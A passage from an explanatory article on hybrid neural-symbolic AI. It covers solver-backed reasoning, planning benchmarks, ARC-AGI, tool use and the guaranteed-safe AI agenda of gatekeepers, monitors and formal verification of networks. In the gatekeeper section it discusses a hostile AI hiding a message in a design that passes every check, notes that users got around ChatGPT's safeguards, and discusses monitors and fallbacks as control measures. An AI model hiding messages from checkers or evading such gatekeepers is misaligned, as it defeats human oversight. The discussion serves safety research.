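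| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 35.1% | 43.0% |

On the law school puzzles, only about a third of the translations ran. For the rest, Logic-LM fell back on the model's reasoning in words.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar design that translates each problem ten times and takes the majority answer. With GPT-4 it scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points more than reasoning in words. Having the models write the logic and then answer without the solver brought no apparent benefit. The gain therefore came from the solver and not from writing formulas, so LINC passes the middle counting rule on ProofWriter for 2023.

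On FOLIO, LINC and GPT-4's reasoning in words were about equally accurate but failed in different ways. One problem included the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*, but not that Harry is a person, so the solver could not conclude that he gained knowledge. When GPT-4 reasoned in words, it had no trouble with such unstated facts but sometimes committed elementary fallacies, such as inferring A from B because A implies B.

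### The same puzzles without a solver

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that a solver helps most when a problem states its rules explicitly but has a great many possible answers. The classic case is the zebra puzzle, which gives a list of clues for working out features such as the colour, owner and pet of each house in a row. With six houses and six features, there are 720⁶, or about 10¹⁷, ways to fill in the grid. GPT-4o solved 28% of a standard set when it reasoned in words and 72% when it wrote a Python program for a constraint solver. On a test of everyday scientific reasoning, where much goes unstated, translating the problems for a solver cut its score from 82% to 27%.

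Unlike GPT-4o, however, newer models reason at length before answering. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, who built the zebra test, reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o1 solved 81% of the puzzles without a solver, more than GPT-4o solved with one.

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on PrOntoQA. In June 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly perfectly without a solver. The problems needed only one to three reasoning steps, although irrelevant statements and false premises made them harder.

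The same study shows that a solver can still help small language models. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which fit on a single consumer graphics card, also became nearly perfect when they only had to translate the problem for Z3, a widely used solver. They were more accurate than the much larger DeepSeek R1 and used about 20% as much computation. Z3 took 1 to 10 milliseconds per problem.

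McGinness and Baumgartner also caught some of the silent translation errors by running each question twice, once as written and once negated. If the solver returned the same result both times, something was missing or contradictory, and the model had to repair its translation. This check cannot catch a translation that is consistent but wrong. It would catch the one-way error in the Karen puzzle, but only if the puzzle were guaranteed to have a definite answer.

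Models still differ widely on formal reasoning. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 89% on a task involving formal proofs, Grok 4 scored 82% and o3-mini scored 31%. So leading models no longer need a solver to be accurate on short logic puzzles, but a solver still saves computation and produces an answer that someone can check.

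### Planning

Planning went through the same change, more publicly. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and a solution is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each action requires and changes. A program called a validator can then check any proposed plan exactly.

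Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argued that language models can't plan by themselves and can't reliably check their own plans. He and his colleagues developed PlanBench, a set of planning tests, and proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which the language model suggests a plan and exact checkers look for faults, such as lifting a block that has another on top. The system adds the faults to a new prompt and repeats the loop until a plan passes every check or the attempts run out. A plan that passes every check is correct, provided the actions were described correctly.

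GPT-4 alone solved about a third of PlanBench's block-stacking problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker, it solved 82%. When the researchers disguised the same problems by giving the actions misleading names, the feedback helped much less and the score stayed near 10%. In September 2024 o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, scored 97.8% on the ordinary version and 52.8% on the disguised one without a checker.

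*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) updates the comparison with a different hybrid. The language model translates the problem into PDDL, a classical planner finds the plan, and the validator's error logs go back to the model for up to four rounds.

| PlanBench task | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With planner | GPT-5.4 alone | With planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
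| Depots | 99.2% | 99.0% | 21.3% | 90.0% |
| Logistics | 96.8% | 97.5% | 49.3% | 100% |
| Disguised block-stacking | 97.0% | 97.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Disguised logistics | 97.5% | 97.3% | 7.3% | 100% |

The planner's large gain in the GPT-5.4 column is weak evidence for hybrids, because GPT-5.4 did surprisingly badly without a planner. It averaged 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 was probably running with little or no reasoning time, though La Malfa and colleagues do not discuss this. The Gemini column better reflects what a model can do, and the planner did not improve those results.

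PlanBench is also easy by the standards of the planning field. Its block-stacking problems have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models without tools on 360 newly generated problems from eight areas of the 2023 International Planning Competition, some with up to 477 blocks. A validator checked every plan.

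| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The numbers are problems solved out of 360. Marcus has continued to list planning among the persistent weaknesses of language models, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The classical planners still solved about twice as many problems as Gemini in one area, Rovers, and the best of the three planners tested for each area would together have solved at least 253 problems. They usually finish within seconds on one processor core, while the language models use orders of magnitude more energy. Corrêa and colleagues judge that classical planners also still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan rather than any plan.

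Gemini also failed on 115 problems. Without the validator, a user would have had no sure way to tell a bad plan from a good one, so there was still a case for an exact checker, though no longer for an exact planner.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, test whether a system can pick up a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

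Program search did best at first. The winner of a 2020 contest combined hand-written grid operations, such as rotating or cropping, until a combination reproduced all the examples. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research instead had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, and kept the ones that worked on the examples. The table gives milestones on the first two versions of the test, with costs estimated by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

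| Version | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search over hand-written operations (2020) | About 20% | – |
| 1 | GPT-4o, answering directly (2024) | 5% | – |
| 1 | GPT-4o, writing and testing programs (2024) | About 42% | – |
| 1 | o3 preview, high compute (December 2024) | 88% | About $4,500 |
| 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 90.5% | About $12 |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 31% | Under $1 |
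| 2 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's program-writing loop (December 2025) | 54% | About $31 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 77% | About $1 |

The last three rows show how briefly a hybrid can lead. The start-up Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that writes, tests and revises programs, and gained 23 points at more than 30 times the cost. About two months later, the next Gemini model beat that score by another 23 points without the loop. o3 had earlier overtaken Greenblatt's method in the same way.

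The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Leading models scored below 1% at its launch, but those models are now several releases old.

### Trained end to end, running code

End-to-end models are getting harder to define. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools. During a task, the model writes code, a Python interpreter runs it exactly, and the output returns to the model as text. The model can repeat this many times. It can also search the web, or load Z3 and translate a puzzle into a form Z3 can solve, which would reproduce the design of Logic-LM without anyone having planned it.

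The network learned its part end to end, but the running system includes exact symbolic steps. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) proposes that a model that writes a program, together with the machinery that executes it, counts as neurosymbolic. A network does not qualify just because it is implemented in Python or has words as its input and output. He warns that the code in such a hybrid can have unintended consequences when nobody has given it a formal meaning.

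### Did tools vindicate the hybrids?

Gary Marcus has argued for hybrids for decades and thinks the matter is settled. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, recalls that Geoffrey Hinton compared combining neural networks with symbolic methods to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Yet OpenAI gave its models a Python interpreter in 2023, and they got better. Marcus also cites an Apple study in which models that could not run code failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight rings, while another group got much better results by letting them write code. His strongest evidence comes from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, whose scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, seemed to level off as training grew and then jumped when the model could use tools.

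In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus extended the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a long stretch of if-then logic with 486 branch points. Marcus concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

Defenders of scaling reply that the companies gave the model a general tool and let it learn when the tool is useful, and that nobody wrote down how to solve the problems. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* thought Marcus was surrendering, since by his standard the major companies had been "winning" for his side since 2022.

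The two sides disagree about some facts as well as about the meaning of "neurosymbolic". Marcus writes that OpenAI built in the use of the interpreter "rather than learning it". For o3 this is at most partly right, because people built and connected the interpreter, but by OpenAI's account the model learned when to call it.

Scores with and without tools show how much the tools contribute. According to OpenAI, o3 scored 88.9% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 98.4% with Python. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them. Seven months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44% without tools and 51% with them. So tools help the best models on the hardest questions, but the next generation tends to catch up without them. Humanity's Last Exam is also a poor test of symbolic reasoning in particular,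 because Grok's tools included web search as well as Python, so some of its gain may have come from looking up facts.

The Tower of Hanoi result is similarly dated. Solving the puzzle with eight rings takes 255 moves. Corrêa and colleagues report several valid plans of more than 200 steps from models without tools, including one of 1,729 steps from GPT-5. Those plans were for different problems, but they show that models can now produce long sequences of exact steps.

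For Claude Code, the useful experiment is to change the model while keeping the surrounding program fixed. The SWE-bench team, who test models on 500 real software problems, did this with a program of about 100 lines that does little more than let the model type commands. GPT-4o solved about 22% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.5 about 74%. The program had hardly any if-then logic, so such logic cannot explain the gap. But every model depended on an exact component, the computer's command line, to run code and see what failed.

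Marcus is therefore right that the strongest systems use symbolic tools, and that people who ridiculed combining them with neural networks were wrong. Coding agents probably pass the middle rule, because an agent that could not run its code would do worse than one that could. They fail the strict rule, because the interpreter contains no knowledge of how to fix bugs. But Marcus is wrong to contrast symbolic tools with scaling, since better networks made much better use of the same simple tool.

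### Does the bitter lesson apply to language?

Sutton's clearest examples come from games, where a program can generate its own experience by playing. Rogers argues that language is different because people have to write the text a model learns from, and much of what the model has to learn is what they know. In this view, language models succeeded by absorbing human knowledge on a huge scale, so they are weak evidence that computation can replace that knowledge. Model-generated text can provide more examples of how a summary looks, but it can't supply new facts about the world.

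In a 2025 interview, Sutton himself called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He suspects that systems learning from their own experience may overtake language models. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, answers that learning everything from scratch would amount to rerunning evolution, and that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation.

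Although the objection is good, it gives little support to hand-built symbolic systems. Cyc and the language models both depended on human knowledge, but Lenat's approach needed experts to write that knowledge as axioms, one by one. The objection is also weaker where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and some programming, because a model can then learn from its own attempts, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

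It applies more strongly to verification. A language model can learn the exceptions to "people love their children" from millions of stories without anyone listing them. But then nobody can identify the rule the model follows or check it against a specification, and people still have to write any specification that concerns everyday life.

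## Architectures built around a world model, a specification and a verifier

A small but prominent group of researchers wants to write such specifications anyway and build advanced AI around them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of the idea. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Proponents of these architectures start from the fact that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Proponents also compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before a better theory of structures cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

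### The three parts and their levels

The world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action, the safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier uses the world model to check the AI's behaviour against the specification. For the route planner, the world model is the street map, the specification is the rule that every move must be legal, and the verifier is the program that follows the route.

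Without a world model, a verifier can check only what the AI outputs. It could confirm that the command to a robot's motor stays below a certain voltage, but not that the arm will miss the person standing next to it.

The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to predict everything exactly. When in doubt, it should include too much rather than too little. The model gives an event a probability when the odds are known. Otherwise it lists everything that could happen, and the verifier has to check each possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what people might do without assigning probabilities, because a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to human-level AI.

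They grade possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
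| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same attacks, also using the system's internal states |
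| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same search, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

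The same level number doesn't indicate the same strength in every column. A level 4 world model is almost the strongest possible, while a level 4 verifier is still a form of testing. MuZero's hidden states would count as a level 1 world model because they give good predictions but nobody can read them. The Python rules that Gemini wrote for board and card games would reach level 2 or 3, depending on whether an expert audited them.

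A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. For formal proofs, level 9 is enough, because people can trust a short proof checker instead of reading the proof, as they do with Lean. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a much looser model of the people around it.

### A gatekeeper for a car

The AI inside such a system can be an ordinary end-to-end model that nobody understands or trusts, because a gatekeeper checks each action it proposes before the system carries it out. The verifier uses the world model to check the action's possible results against the specification. If the action fails, a simpler and safer controller takes over, because switching everything off is often unsafe, as it would be in a moving car.

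Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 70 metres away. According to its world model, the brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second, so it needs at most 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The AI proposes to hold its speed for one more second. That would leave 50 metres, so the gatekeeper allows it. A second later the AI makes the same proposal, which would leave only 30 metres. The gatekeeper blocks it and applies the brakes, and the car stops with at least 10 metres to spare.

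Simplex, an architecture that control engineers developed in the 1990s, runs an advanced but unproven controller alongside a simple, well-understood one that serves as a fallback. When an AI drives a car, for example, the verifier only has to check that the fallback could still save the car after the next step, rather than judge the AI's whole driving plan. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, favours a variant called black-box Simplex (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead, and designers only have to define the states from which the fallback can recover, rather than safety in general.

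Shielding is a closely related method in reinforcement learning. Engineers describe the environment as a set of states and the possible moves between them, then compute which actions risk breaking a safety rule. The shield removes those actions from the agent's options, or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. A shield can also operate during training, so the agent can learn to do well with the remaining actions.

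A hostile AI could do harm even when a gatekeeper restricts it to permitted actions, because it can still choose among them. For example, it could hide a message in a design that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This works for problems with a single correct answer, but most programs can be written correctly in many ways. For those, she suggests a looser limit on how much choice the AI has.

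### What blocking costs

Let *a* be the share of proposals that pass, P the model's average performance and B the fallback's. The average performance of the whole system is

aP + (1 − a)B

The table sets P at 100 and shows the result for fallbacks of different quality.

| Share that passes | B = 95 | B = 60 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.95 | 99.6 | 99 |
| 90% | 99.5 | 96 | 90 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 80 | 50 |

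So how much performance a system loses to verification depends on the fallback as much as on the verifier. Where engineers already have a good conventional controller, a verifier can block half of the proposals and the system loses very little. For a general assistant, the obvious fallback is to do nothing, so the system loses the full value of every blocked proposal.

The formula makes gatekeepers look slightly better than they are, because it leaves out the time and computation that verification takes and assumes that blocked proposals are no more valuable than the others. In practice, unusual plans are probably harder to verify than routine ones, and they are also where a more capable model has the most to offer.

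Measurements are scarce, and the main text of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains none. The results for shielding are encouraging. Nils Jansen and colleagues reported in 2020 that in the game Pac-Man and a task for service robots, learning with a shield took orders of magnitude fewer training episodes than learning without one. But faster training is little evidence of how much performance an already good model loses when it is gated. For planning problems, a validator barely reduces performance, because it blocks only plans that don't work.

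Both of these cases had a precise model of the task. The serious errors come from conservative models. On a dry road, the car's brakes might slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and it could stop in 25 metres. The AI's second proposal left 30 metres, so it was safe, but the gatekeeper blocked it only because the model also had to allow for rain.

### Could such systems compete?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach could plausibly deliver guarantees "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". They give several reasons, some of which have held up better than others since 2024.

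The design places no restriction on the AI inside, which is an advantage over older hybrids, whose builders had to replace part of the network with rules. But the customer gets the performance of the whole system, including the gatekeeper.

They also expected AI to take over the work of writing proofs. This was mostly hope in 2024, but there is now excellent evidence for it. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a discussion of the agenda by two more of Dalrymple's co-authors, reported that many researchers expected PhD-level theorem proving in about two years. That forecast was roughly right, or perhaps too cautious, given how quickly agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026.

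In the same document's hopeful scenario for 2025, which did not happen, a fine-tuned open model rewrites the world's software with proofs, and software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear.

There is much less evidence that AI can write the world models. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft them, suggest edits and look for surprising counterexamples, while people keep the final model readable. Language models can already write the rules of simple board games as code, but Aguilar Martín's experiments showed that such code can pass every test and still lack an important rule. These games also come with a rulebook to translate, which a hospital or a supply chain lacks.

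Another argument for these architectures is that a world model and a specification can be reused for successive AI systems, whereas a developer has to repeat a set of safety tests for each new one. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that verification would get cheaper over time, so developers would be less tempted to skip it. This seems plausible for a power grid, whose equipment changes slowly, but nobody has shown it for an assistant whose users keep finding new uses for it.

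The paper's examples of possible applications vary in the same way. For translating code from one programming language to another, the specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and has none of the security flaws on a stated list. Researchers have already solved simple cases. For medical diagnosis, the world model is a model of the human body, and the specification is that the system should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, which no machine could check as it stands.

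Ammann has since narrowed the scope she proposes for the approach. She doesn't consider it promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to allow a formal specification of safety. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, and hopes to cover a broad range of uses by building many narrow systems with the same workflow. She also excludes AI that could discover and exploit new physics. Meanwhile, ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple pursued the design, has changed the direction of its programme.

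These limits matter for outcome (a) in the forecast, which requires a gatekeeper that covers general use of a leading AI system. Conversation is a large part of general use, and one of the approach's main defenders doesn't expect the approach to cover it.

### How much a guarantee is worth

The guarantee depends on the world model. Let *e* be the verifier's bound on the probability of harm when the model is right, and *d* the probability that the model fails. In the worst case every failure of the model causes harm, so the total risk is at most

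e + d

If *e* is one in a million and *d* is one in a hundred, the total is 0.010001. A proof a thousand times stronger would reduce it only to 0.010000001, because almost all of the risk comes from the model, and better proofs don't reduce that part.

Ice causes such a failure for the car. If the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 67 metres to stop but has only 50 when the gatekeeper takes over, so it hits the obstacle even though the verifier made no mistake.

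Small errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. This is a good reason to do as they suggest and verify short stretches of behaviour, renewing the approval each time.

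They also want a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands control to the fallback when the two diverge. If the monitor caught 99% of model failures in time, the bound in the example would fall from about one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand. Catching them in time is the hard part, because a monitor that detects the ice only when the car brakes detects it too late.

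Someone also has to estimate *d*, which no proof can supply, and the natural way is to test the model. After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support a *d* of one in a hundred, and one in a million would take about three million, all under realistic conditions. The approach therefore still faces the limits of testing that it was supposed to escape. But the testing is easier, because measuring braking distances on different roads is far simpler than testing everything an AI driver might do.

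An engineer can also reduce *d* by making the model more cautious. If the car's model had allowed for ice, the gatekeeper would have blocked the AI's first proposal too. But this also lowers *a*, and with it the system's performance. Much of the argument about this design is about whether there are important tasks for which a model can be cautious enough to be trusted while the gatekeeper still lets most good actions through.

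### Has the difficulty only moved?

Andrew Dickson, who published a long critique in 2024, thinks such tasks are rare. Ammann quotes his example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed, but their proofs didn't cover the landing or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson adds that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on its starting state, which nobody can collect for most threats.

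Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is always true, the verifier can rely on it without anyone measuring every molecule. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was hard to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

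The robot is a better example of useful modelling than of safe modelling. It can be wrong now and then because a mistake only loses it a point. A guarantee needs a known limit on the error, and Ammann acknowledges that the springs don't provide one.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is a harder critic to dismiss, because he likes formal methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs, and he declined an offer to co-author the guaranteed-safe paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

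Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that reliably work, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI's weights, where nobody can read or audit it.

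But moving the difficulty from solving a task to describing it can be worthwhile if the description is much simpler than the solution. The rules of chess, the paper's own example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and Fermat's Last Theorem is far shorter than its proof. The approach should work best on tasks like these. It's far from clear that running an office or advising a patient is such a task.

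The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how replies to critics can make the problem easier by narrowing the guarantee. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had earlier proposed that machines that synthesise DNA accept only sequences that are provably safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson thinks it would require simulating an entire body. Ammann answers that to show a virus can't infect people, one only needs to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This check would block some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover toxins, which don't have to work like viruses.

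Omohundro gives a different answer in the comments on Ammann's post. He says he never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would cover only the claim that the machine can't make any others. That is much more feasible, and it would be useful against a rogue AI. It also concedes Hatfield-Dodds's point, because the board now has to make the hard biological judgement. And this proposal is much less ambitious than the one in the paper Omohundro co-signed, which describes an AI able to verify that a given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound.

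Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights of large models are far too complex for formal proofs. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but answer that a gatekeeper needs proofs only about what the model proposes.

They disagree more sharply about whether the result would be useful enough. Omohundro thinks a powerful AI could take formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs, and that this would be enough for any problem people want solved. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks a restricted tool would not stay restricted, because somebody will run it in a loop, asking which action to take next. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work can be formally specified. The competitiveness claim depends on that fraction, but none of the replies includes an estimate.

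In response to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and said that if the agenda's advocates believed they had a guarantee, planning for a monitor would be pointless. The second remark is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed" but unfair to the design, because a guarantee that depends on a model needs something to monitor that model.

Some of the people working on the agenda now describe it more modestly. Quinn Dougherty, who wrote a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, explains in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) that a proof closes the gap between a program and its specification but not the gap between the specification and the world. He now presents formal proof as one imperfect layer of defence among several, and has renamed the newsletter to reflect this. He says Omohundro would still rather try to close the second gap.

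### The bet on an unpickable lock

One of the 14 projects listed in *Provably Safe AI* is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. A lock is a small object that engineers understand well, but the proof would have to cover real metal parts and an inventive attacker. Omohundro suggested separating the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks whether the shape is correct. In ordinary locks one mechanism does both, and lockpickers exploit this.

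In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would try to make the lock, or that it would fail in design or manufacture or be picked. He also offered to bet against the list's other physical projects and a planned library of machine-learning methods with proven bounds. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was recommending the projects rather than predicting that they would happen. Another co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper accepted the bet on the lock, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

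They agreed on these terms:

| Deadline | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | No formally verified design exists, or the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or manufacturers have made fewer than three matching locks | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Somebody has picked the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts and failed | The co-author wins |
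| End of 2027 | It's unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or nobody has made a credible attempt | Both give half their stake to charity |

The design also has to allow at least a thousand different keys, and attackers can study it in advance. A moderator of the forum LessWrong agreed to arbitrate and could put the question to a vote of the site's team. Commenters pointed out that the bet already had a specification problem, since somebody would have to define "picking". One asked whether using an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape would count.

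At these odds, the co-author breaks even if the lock has a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of success. By January 2026 the co-author's own estimate had fallen below 10%. No relevant project had started in the previous six months, but the co-author did not concede because it was unclear how much AI alone might speed things up. The discussion contains no record of a verified design since then, and in early December 2026 less than four weeks remain before the first deadline, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win.

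His win won't show that such a lock is impossible, because apparently nobody tried to build one, and $10,000 doesn't pay for much engineering. But AI systems became able to write proofs millions of lines long during the two years of the bet, so a shortage of proving power is a poor explanation for the lock's absence. The lock still needed a funder and a formal model of mechanical engineering, which is a separate project on the same list.

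## Proving properties of neural networks directly

A gatekeeper checks what an AI proposes but does not examine the network itself. The alternative is to prove, before deployment, that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some region. If the proof succeeds, the system needs no fallback for that property.

### Two neurons by hand

Most of this research concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The network below has one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

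h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x is how many metres a car is to the right of the lane's centre (negative if the car is to the left), and y is the strength of the steering correction. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each neuron in turn. Here h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier can't confirm the specification. But the specification is true, because y is the car's distance from the centre, which is at most 1. The bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, when one of them is always zero.

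Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the verifier picks an undecided neuron, splits on whether it is on or off, recomputes the bounds, and keeps splitting until it has settled every case, found a real violation, or run out of time. With 300 undecided neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

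Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2. Adding those two results gives 2a, which also lies between −2 and 2. The interval method gives −4 to 4, because it keeps only the two ranges and loses the fact that both came from the same a and b. If every layer took sums and differences like this, the range would be 1,024 times too wide after 20 layers.

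Better methods bound each neuron with straight lines that still depend on the original input. In the steering example, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the specification without splitting. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines such lines with branch-and-bound.

### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of networks and specifications. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The table shows some of the tasks.

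| Benchmark | Parameters in its largest network | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Small changes to some or all pixels don't change a photograph's label |
| cGAN | 68 million | A generated picture of a car matches the requested distance, as judged by a second network |
| ml4acopf | 680,000 | Predicted power-grid settings stay within tolerance of the physical limits |
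| ViT | 76,000 | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label given by a vision transformer |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advice for avoiding aircraft collisions obeys ten rules |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same category |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | A controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable |

α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. In 1,982 of these it proved the property, and in the others it found a violation. That 94% is not the share of real networks that anyone can verify, because the organisers' benchmarks consist of problems that at least some tools have a chance of solving within minutes.

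Leading labs don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's largest vision transformer, which is closer in design to a language model. Even these ratios make verifiers look more capable than they are. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel, and the transformer benchmark uses networks that were made shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them. Its two transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

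AI is already good at building the verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the competition, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Other tools were less reliable. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An independent program can recheck a Lean proof, but the competition still accepts an answer of "proved" without a proof. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for these answers as a longer-term goal.

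### The cost in accuracy

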